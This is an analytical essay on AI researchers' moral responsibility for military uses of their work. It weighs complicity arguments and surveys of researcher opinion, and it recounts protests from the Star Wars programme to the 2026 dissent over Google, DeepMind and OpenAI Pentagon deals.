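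Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had been a conscientious objector, has refused military funding since the late 1970s. According to Wikiwand's *Benjamin Kuipers*, he found during a year of DARPA-funded research that the people interested in his work wanted to build cruise missiles. He refuses military money even for harmless projects, although he accepts that military agencies fund some "virtuous research". He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". A researcher who judged each grant on its merits might avoid more harm and give up fewer good projects, but colleagues would be less likely to notice that position and copy it.

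The most demanding of the five proposals comes from Cook (2021), in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, an appeal to researchers who study AI and games. In five years of papers from two conferences, Cook found 28 with military funding or authors, and 15 of those came from the latest year. He called this presence grossly inappropriate at best and "complicity with killing and oppression" at worst. His four proposals were:

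- Reject papers from authors who work for armed forces, intelligence agencies, military schools or defence companies.
- Reject papers with stated military aims, such as command systems or autonomous weapons.
- Make authors disclose indirect military links, such as a defence body's role in a civilian grant.
- Help colleagues move away from defence money, even when it pays for non-military research.

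Cook acknowledged that grants keep researchers employed, and that some need a job to keep their visas. Disclosure seems the best of his ideas, since it takes little effort and gives readers information they need. Banning authors by employer is much cruder. It would exclude a lecturer at a naval college who wrote about chess, but admit a university researcher whose planning method was labelled civilian but suited a missile battery.

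### Are tools neutral?

People who make dangerous things often say that they only build tools and others decide how to use them. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, Platt (2018) remembers an interviewer who said of nuclear weapons, "Other people decide what we need, we just build them." Platt doubted that this would help the interviewer at a war crimes trial. The excuse is better for a hammer, whose maker nobody blames for a murder, than for a nuclear weapon, which has only a few possible uses.

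Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, consider whether civilian AI is more like the hammer. They argue that people are responsible for the uses of their work that they could reasonably foresee, whatever they intended. If a villain has secretly built a machine that kills somebody whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, and you happen to do so, you have helped to cause a death but are not to blame, because you couldn't have foreseen it. But if you throw a rock at someone's head without thinking about where it will land, you are still to blame, because you could have foreseen the harm.

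Researchers and engineers can easily foresee that armies will use civilian AI, because armies already use it. Trusilo and Danks describe Palantir's demonstration of a battlefield assistant that suggested courses of action. Palantir had adapted it from an open language model by EleutherAI, though there is no sign that the original developers had military use in mind. Ukraine has used commercial facial recognition to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators.

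Their answer to the hammer objection is that AI multiplies the power of other technologies. Aircraft technology helps a missile fly, but AI can also help design the missile, choose its target and coordinate the attack. This is true, but it mainly shows that the possible harm is greater, and a hammer maker can foresee murders too. Control seems to be the more important difference, because a lab that runs its own model can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account, and a hammer maker can't.

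Trusilo and Danks argue that developers can reduce or even eliminate their responsibility by taking precautions. Before release, developers should compare what novices and experts can do with a model, much as the biology uplift trials did. They should hide a watermark in the model's internal numbers so investigators can trace a copy to its maker. They should also monitor military uses and report them to a government-led body.

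These steps are worthwhile but don't seem to remove responsibility altogether. A watermark helps only after investigators have obtained the copy, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. Reporting is also a weak safeguard if the government receiving the reports is misusing the model.

### Research that seems far from any war

A researcher who works on a general problem may feel far removed from the military uses of the work. The war scholar P. W. Singer is critical of this attitude. A radio report (KCUR, 2014) quotes his account of a roboticist who was building a baseball-playing robot for the Navy and claimed to have nothing to do with war. Singer pointed out that tracking and intercepting a fly ball is much like tracking and intercepting a missile.

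Security agencies often pay for research because they expect to use it later. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) reached this conclusion in a report on the university's partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In the school's view, the partnership ties the university to the weapons programme even if researchers also use the computers involved for other problems. The Pentagon's calls for basic research often name military applications.

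An agency may hope that the research it funds will have military uses, but most basic research never contributes to a weapon, and the research that does usually contributes to many other things as well. A researcher who publishes a better way to find edges in photographs can foresee that an army might use it, but not which army, or whether that army will defend a city or destroy one. Being this far from the eventual use is a good reason to blame researchers less, but it does not justify ignoring the subject, because they can still ask what a sponsor wants and choose what to publish.

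### Too many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system, including researchers, engineers, data labelers, managers and customers. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases "the problem of many hands", as NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* explains. Looking for one culprit may create a scapegoat and leave the real fault uncorrected.

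In the 1990s Nissenbaum named the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to a harm as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were treating software errors as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Mistakes by several people and organisations contributed to the accidents.

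The objection explains why it is hard to find out who is responsible, but it does not show that nobody is. If ten people carry a bomb that one person could have carried, each of them may still be fully to blame, because one person's guilt does not shrink when others share it. Organisations can avoid much of the difficulty of tracing responsibility by recording who approved each decision.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further, using the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 as an example. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the fires would have killed roughly as many people if any one of them had been absent. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* reports his conclusion that people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes. An airman who said he didn't care because he personally had changed nothing would be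 missing something important. Being accountable does not make each airman as guilty as the commanders, and it may require only regret, honesty and some effort to repair the damage.

### Someone else would do it

The replaceability argument is the hardest objection to answer, because its factual claim is often true. If an engineer refuses to work on a weapon, the company will probably hire another. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper (Glover, 2003, Polish translation). His main example was a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he couldn't simply answer that the work is wrong whatever happens.

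Glover began with harms too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have hurt no one, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) calls this the principle of divisibility.

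By the same principle, a delay of even a few weeks matters. Suppose an army will use a faulty targeting system until a war ends on a fixed date, and the system causes two wrongful deaths a week. An engineer refuses to work on it, and the company needs time to find a replacement, so the system arrives three weeks late. The refusal has prevented six wrongful deaths, even though another engineer did the work.

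The company might release software only every twelve weeks, so a short delay usually makes no difference. If the engineer doesn't know how close the project is to its deadline, there is a one in four chance that losing three weeks will make it miss a release. That would delay the system by twelve weeks and prevent 24 deaths, so the expected number of deaths prevented is still six. Kagan (2011) uses similar reasoning for cases in which no single act seems to matter, since a small chance of making a big difference can be as important as a certainty of making a small one.

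Other assumptions change the answer:

| What happens after the refusal | Effect on wrongful deaths |
|---|---|
| The system arrives three weeks late and is no worse | Six fewer |
| The replacement is careless, and the system causes three deaths a week instead of two | Six fewer at first, but more overall after six weeks of use |
| The army uses each system for a fixed period, however late it arrives | Mostly the same number, three weeks later |
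| The system is more precise than the old methods and would have prevented two deaths a week | Six more |

Wiener worried that engineers who quit would leave the work to irresponsible replacements. This argument can justify staying, but only for someone who has the power to make the system safer and would use it. Many people overestimate their own influence, and wanting to keep their salaries gives them a reason to accept the argument.

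Glover thought that side effects usually decide the matter. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do something useful instead, which the person who takes it might not have done. Refusing on principle can also make such work slightly less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job while despising it, and perhaps works slowly on purpose, may get used to deceiving people. Small effects can also grow, as when each resignation makes the next one easier.

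Glover admitted that side effects don't always outweigh other considerations. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job. Glover was also suspicious of people who refuse mainly to avoid doing wrong themselves when others suffer as a result, though he admired the character that such refusals often show.

Employees can weaken the replaceability argument by acting together. When Microsoft workers objected in 2018 to JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, they knew another company might take it. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports that they asked that company's workers to refuse too, writing, "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position." Whether such an appeal succeeds depends on how many people accept it and how scarce their skills are.

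### How much responsibility for whom?

Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a way to grade responsibility for helping others to do wrong. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong committed by somebody else. People who commit the wrong together each bear full responsibility for it, and are not merely complicit. Somebody whose behaviour could not have affected the wrong is not complicit.

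A summary of their 2013 book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their grading as a formula:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility for helping, which depends on whether they acted freely and whether they knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to. B is how bad the main wrong is. C is the size of the contribution, including how essential it was, how close it was to the harm, and whether the person could have reversed it. S is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the safe at gunpoint contributes a lot but does not act freely, so both R and the teller's blame are zero.

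Suppose a military unit uses AI to choose targets and knowingly ignores the laws that protect civilians. Three people contributed to the software: a university researcher whose 1970s work on computer vision is still part of its image recognition, an employee of a frontier lab who trained the language model in 2026, and a company engineer who works with the unit. Let B be 1, and suppose none of them wants civilians to die, so S is 0. The other values are invented to show how the formula works.

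| Person | R | C | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision researcher, 1970s | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Model trainer, 2026 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Engineer with the unit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The vision researcher deserves almost no blame. The researcher knew that ARPA was a military agency, and after the Mansfield Amendment the agency openly looked for military uses. But this unit and this war were half a century away, and other people later made thousands of decisions about the software. If still alive, the researcher may have a modest duty to speak publicly, since the public listens to pioneers.

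The model trainer has read about the contracts with the Pentagon and can probably find another job. But hundreds of colleagues worked on the same model, most of its users are civilians, and the trainer can't see what happens on a secret network. The verdict under Kutz's principle is less certain, because it is unclear whether training a general-purpose model counts as intentionally taking part in a war. It would be reasonable to expect the trainer to ask what limits the company has agreed to, and to object if there are none.

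The engineer placed with the unit can see what the system does and stop helping at once. If the engineer also wanted the civilians dead, with S at 0.5, the formula would add another 0.45. An engineer who knowingly set up the software for an unlawful attack would probably be a full partner in the crime. Lawyers might disagree about a borderline order, but a civilian employee can resign more easily than a soldier.

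Multiplying by B matters as much as the differences between the three people. If the unit is fighting lawfully in a just war, B is zero, and nobody is complicit because there is no wrong. The formula doesn't show whether military work is wrong in the first place.

### A duty to help

Many engineers think they have a duty to work for the armed forces. Historians and philosophers have long argued about it. At the New York Academy of Sciences, the Yale historian Daniel Kevles said scientists face troublesome questions about whether they owe the state their expertise, including for destructive purposes.

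Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that researchers and engineers do share responsibility. In their view, Silicon Valley grew up with public money and under the protection of American power, so its engineers owe the country something in return. Instead, they say, many of the best have spent their careers on advertising and photo-sharing apps. They argue that rival states will not pause while Americans debate the ethics of AI weapons. They add that in a democracy, elected leaders decide when to fight, and the soldiers who carry out that decision deserve the best tools engineers can make.

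Critics who argue from benefit usually treat military funding as a reason for guilt, but Karp and Zamiska treat it as a debt to repay. Karp's large financial interest in this conclusion doesn't make it false. Ukrainians have used commercial drones and software to defend themselves against an invasion. If every engineer outside Ukraine had refused to help, more Ukrainians would probably have died or lost their homes. Engineers who refuse can therefore also share responsibility for harm, at least if failing to prevent foreseeable harm can be as bad as causing it. Glover doubted that there was much moral difference between the two, so it would be hard for him to reject this reasoning.

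But the duty has limits. People can meet an obligation to their country by working in medicine or paying taxes, and democracies have often allowed conscientious objectors to serve in other ways. An elected government can also start an unjust war. And a duty to help defend a democracy does not automatically cover arms sales to other governments.

Dario Amodei has tried to define the limits of this duty. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority over autocracies and share AI's benefits with countries that cooperate. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He was wary of autonomous weapons but thought democracies might have legitimate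 uses for them.

This test is more useful to an engineer than total refusal or total obedience, and Anthropic accepted heavy costs when it applied part of it. But it does little to address the danger that a race for superiority could itself cause accidents or a war, even if every democracy kept its promises to its own citizens.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has written about AI and society since the 1990s, has taken money from the US military and does not object to others doing so. But she objects when researchers suggest that a robot could be responsible for its actions, because this lets a president or a company blame the robot for a bad decision. In 2010 she helped write a set of principles for British research councils. One is that people should not design robots as weapons "except for national security reasons", and another is that it should be possible to find out who is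 responsible for any robot.

Her position shows that someone can accept military money and still take responsibility seriously. But almost every government would claim the national security exception for its weapons, so that principle would restrain private buyers much more than armies. The principle about finding out who is responsible would do more to restrain armies, if armies let outsiders apply it.

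### What AI researchers think

The surveys of AI researchers that dealt directly with military work are several years old. In the newest large survey relevant to the subject, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about dangers from AI, but not whether they would work for an army. About 73% saw cause for substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful weapons, and about as many did about authoritarian rulers using it to control their people. Concern about malign use is therefore common within the field as well as among its critics.

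Baobao Zhang and colleagues published a more direct survey in 2021. In autumn 2019 they questioned 524 people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for military surveillance and 6% for logistics. Respondents generally had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest.

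In 2020 Catherine Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University reported the views of about 160 AI professionals in the United States. Only about a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and more felt positive. Respondents were much happier to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield tools.

Most people in these two surveys judged military work by its purpose. Few seem to have shared Kuipers's view that researchers should refuse all military money, or Karp and Zamiska's that engineers owe the armed forces their help. They answered before ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", so opinions may have changed. That demand also makes it harder for engineers to choose work by its purpose, because someone who would gladly improve logistics can no longer be sure that the same model won't also be used to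 choose targets.

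## What have researchers and engineers done, and did it work?

Protests by researchers and engineers have won promises, delays and one well-known withdrawal by Google, but armed forces have usually found someone else to do the work. Most protesters have objected to a particular weapon, contract or customer. That fits the surveys, in which AI researchers mostly judged military work by its purpose.

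### The software for Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". It would have needed an enormous computer program to tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads within minutes. In 1985 the Pentagon set up a panel of computer scientists to advise on the software, paying each $1,000 a day. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from the panel that June.

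Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work. He argued in eight short essays that nobody could ever trust the software. Programmers would have to write it without knowing what Soviet decoys looked like. They could not test it realistically before a nuclear war, and the war would end before anyone could correct a mistake. He also complained that some colleagues expected the project to fail but welcomed the research money.

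Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had opposed DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, took up David Parnas's case against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and helped organise a public debate at MIT. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum spoke against two members of SDI's computing panel. Separately, by 1986 more than 6,500 academic scientists and graduate students, many of them physicists, had pledged to refuse SDI money.

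The criticism affected the design more than the budget. The remaining panellists agreed that planners had neglected the software, and recommended a looser network of weapons that would not depend on one central program. In 1988 Congress's technology office warned of a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. Congress often gave Reagan less money than he wanted, but the programme still spent about $30 billion and had plenty of willing researchers. The Clinton administration ended it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the most ambitious laser weapons had disappointed. Parnas gave sceptics a good argument, but there is little sign that he shortened the programme.

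### Letters, a pledge and a boycott

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technology, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. The letter publicized the issue widely, but governments had already begun informal talks the year before, and they still have no treaty. Signing was also easy because the letter made demands only of governments.

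Signatories of the institute's July 2018 pledge went further, promising not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone who did. More than 2,400 people, including Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean, and about 160 organisations, including DeepMind, signed at first. Nobody was responsible for judging whether a signatory had broken the promise.

In April 2018, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of the Korean university KAIST, which had opened an AI weapons research centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them until it ruled out autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president gave that assurance within days, and the researchers ended the boycott. It worked partly because a research university needs foreign partners, and partly because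 the demand was easy to meet, as KAIST said it had never planned such weapons. The centre stayed open, and outsiders had no way to check what it did.

### Project Maven

In the same month, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. That October it dropped its bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract.

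A much smaller protest also had some success. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had refused to build an "air gap", which keeps a customer's computers separate from outside networks. Google needed the feature for sensitive military work but postponed it.

None of these gains lasted. Palantir took over much of the Maven work and won a contract for it in 2024 worth up to $480 million. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. The Pentagon now has access to Google's models on air-gapped networks, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026).

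The protest made Google seem unreliable to some Pentagon officials. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some were still reluctant to depend on the company because of what had happened in 2018. This lasting distrust may also have made Google's managers keener to prove that they would not back out again.

### The Google letter of 2026

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees sent a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google had proposed contract wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without suitable human control. The organisers wanted a complete refusal because they thought such wording could not be enforced on a classified network.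 In the letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), the employees warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed the agreement hours later. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter grew to about 1,000 signatures in the following week, but Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces and would continue to.

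Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The review could apparently stop a project that was obviously a weapon. A contract that allows any lawful use is harder to review, because the reviewers cannot know what the customer will do with the model.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), published that July, explains the strategy. Turner guessed that Google would ignore a hundred ordinary engineers who threatened to quit but might listen to a few people who would be very hard to replace. The best candidate was Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge.

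About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. In March Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the brief had added to officials' doubts about the company. Turner may therefore have helped to delay the deal.

Turner also wrote a 25-page counteroffer for Google to put to the Pentagon. It banned autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body would advise on contracts. To make this acceptable to the business, Turner gave Google's cloud division two of the seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. Managers could overrule the body, but all AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, asked two senior policy officials to evaluate the plan.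 Turner says they never replied with a verdict.

At a conference in Paris in February, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI promised its members a poll on a statement supporting Anthropic. According to Turner, it never held the poll or issued a statement.

Turner left on 9 June. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of the story, Turner (2026) guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because such a threat would have won at least one binding limit. That inference is weak, since Pichai might have refused even Dean. This is also one person's account, and Turner does not reveal what Dean said at their lunch.

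Dean left Google in August, the same month Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Turner welcomed Dean's departure but found no public evidence that the Pentagon deal had caused it. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) links the upheaval at DeepMind to more ordinary problems. It is still unknown whether one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal.

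### A union and more resignations

In May DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier lab. The Next Web reported that 98% of the votes cast by DeepMind's British workers favoured the union. But Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that the ballot covered only members of the Communication Workers Union, not the whole staff. Neither article gives the number of voters, so 98% could mean 49 people out of 50 or 490 out of 500.

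The campaigners wanted Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli armed forces, restore the weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. After talks with Google failed, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

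In a sympathetic account, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) expected on 1 December that about 1,200 staff would vote soon. Winning the vote may not give them a say over military contracts. Google argues it need only negotiate about matters like hours and holiday pay, and The Next Web likewise thinks British bargaining law does not extend to corporate strategy. A recognised union could still defend members who speak out or organise a strike. British law has also made it easier for unions to recruit. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that a new right of access led Google to admit a third union, Prospect.

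Other employees resigned. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned on 20 October, objecting to both the Pentagon deal and Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her resignation with the many recent ones over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, resigned the same month. He had told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal.

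Liguori did not change the military contracts but did win a concession for other critics. DeepMind's employment contracts barred staff for life from disparaging the company. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that, after Liguori publicised the clause, Google told its British staff it would not enforce it against former employees who criticised the company. Google had also changed the contracts of new recruits, but researchers still wanted it to amend the old ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

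### Dissent at OpenAI

OpenAI's Pentagon deal in February drew protests from its staff, and at least one senior employee resigned. Customers also boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and within days OpenAI had strengthened the deal's surveillance clause. This is the best example from 2026 of dissent followed by a change in a contract, though it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to staff and how much to customers, because both were protesting at the same time. The Pentagon still kept the term it cared about most, permission for all lawful uses.

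### Why did 2018 work better?

Fewer people signed than in 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell even more than the number.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600, then about 1,000 |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | Almost 5% | About 0.5% |
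| Stage of the contract | Already running, with a renewal to decide | Signed hours after the letter became public |
| Google's response | Did not renew; adopted a weapons pledge | Kept the contract and defended it |

Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened their bargaining power and made it harder to organise. This is plausible for Google as a whole, but 4,500 of its workers signed a petition for layoff protections in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Thousands were evidently still willing to sign a petition, although asking for job security is probably less risky than opposing a Pentagon contract. Layoffs are an even weaker explanation for any difficulty organising at DeepMind, which according to Steinhorn has avoided them for years because it worries about losing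 staff.

Restrictions on internal discussion probably mattered more. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that after the project, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had protested against Nimbus. It never announced the Pentagon deal internally, and a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Yet Turner collected 250 signatures very quickly through a DeepMind discussion channel and private messages. The restrictions may have done more to stop protest from spreading to the rest of Google than from starting.

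Google had more to lose financially by refusing the military's terms in 2026 than by withdrawing from Maven in 2018. Maven was worth only a few million dollars to Google at the time, but by 2026 the company had spent years rebuilding its military business. OpenAI and xAI had also already accepted similar terms, so refusing would have made Google look like the exception. Competition alone does not explain the two decisions, because Google had rivals in 2018 too.

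Google also knew what had happened to Anthropic. Turner warned managers that Google was vulnerable because of its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. Government pressure helps to explain why Google signed such loose terms in April, but not why it dropped its weapons pledge more than a year earlier, before the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic. A company could also offer some resistance and still get government work. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March and received a classified agreement in May.

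The outcome therefore seems to have differed mainly because Google's business had changed, with government pressure making a reversal even less likely. Better organisation might have produced more signatures, but Google's managers had much less to lose by saying yes in 2018.

### Disclosure, impact statements and publication limits

Some researchers have tried to change the rules of their profession, which is slower than fighting one contract but could affect many.

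NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required authors to disclose their funding since 2020. Such rules make it possible to study who pays for research, but they may do little to change how people judge it. Leslie John and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2019 in which a medical journal's reviewers who saw authors' conflicts of interest rated the papers much the same as reviewers who did not.

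NeurIPS also began to ask authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work. Influential older papers had almost never mentioned possible harms, so this at least made authors consider them, but it led to few rejections. In 2020 the conference received more than 9,000 submissions, sent 13 with good technical reviews to ethics reviewers, and rejected four on ethical grounds. The next year it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

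Limits on publication can delay the spread of a technology. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two graduate students released their own copy of the model that August, and OpenAI published the original in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Secrecy lasts longer when few people can repeat the work. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission, including a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite would not work and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The secrecy also helped the United States build its own bomb.

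### Universities and the right to refuse

Universities can review military research or refuse to host it. After student protests, Stanford gave up control of the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and in 1973 MIT separated from the laboratory that designed guidance systems for missiles. Both laboratories continued military work under independent management, so the universities ended their own involvement but also lost any power to supervise the research.

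Japan offers better evidence that a shared rule can reduce participation. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, reaffirmed its opposition to military research and urged universities to review proposals. University applications to the defence ministry's main research programme fell from 58 in 2015 to 12 in 2018, even though the ministry had greatly increased the funding. Applications have since risen again. Governments can also overrule such policies. In 2024 Bavaria banned its universities from adopting clauses that limit them to civilian research.

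DeepMind's campaigners want the right to refuse a project, and a similar right already exists in medicine. Since 1967, British law has allowed doctors and nurses to refuse to take part in abortions. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that this covered hands-on participation but not supervising other staff. A similarly narrow right would protect an engineer who refused to write software for a drone, but it would do little for one who improves Gemini, because the military and civilian versions depend on the same work.

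Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want something stronger than individual refusal: committees with a binding veto over how others use or distribute research. They would give seats to people whom the technology might harm, allow appeals and protect members from retaliation. Their argument is that responsibility gets lost when many people are involved. In their simple model, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

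ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

where n is the number of people or organisations in the chain and α is the chance that each one coordinates with the others. With their default values of six participants and a 95% chance, only about 13% of the responsibility is enforceable. A veto raises this to 100%, but only because the model assumes that it does.

Sahoo and colleagues give mixed historical examples. Medical ethics boards can stop a study before it begins, but international nuclear inspectors can only report a violation, not halt a weapons programme. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile people could take control of a veto committee, and they call for studies of real vetoes. Turner's more modest proposal would have let managers overrule the review body as long as they admitted it, but even that made no progress at Google.

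### Does protest hand the work to less careful firms?

Critics think the protests can make military AI more dangerous. If careful companies refuse to work with the armed forces, the contracts go to companies with fewer scruples, and if careful employees resign, their replacements may raise fewer objections. Maven fits the point about companies, because the project grew without Google or Google's weapons pledge. Anthropic's refusal fits it even better, because the Pentagon lost a supplier that insisted on two firm limits and signed with others that accepted weaker ones.

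The criticism assumes that a careful company can influence what its customer does. Anthropic would have had to give up its limits to keep the contract, and an unrestricted Claude might have been little safer than an unrestricted Gemini. Google remained a supplier and ended up with the loosest known terms. A company that stays can still make its model more reliable, which may save civilian lives, but it cannot prevent deliberate misuse without some power to refuse.

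The same disagreement now divides people who worry about AI safety more generally. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Staff who follow this advice give up whatever influence they have over the next model, but they may become more useful to the public, as Turner and Liguori did when they left DeepMind and described what had happened there. Leaving seems worthwhile for most employees, because few can block a contract. It would be less so for the people on Google's ethics review who kept the company out of the drone swarm contest.
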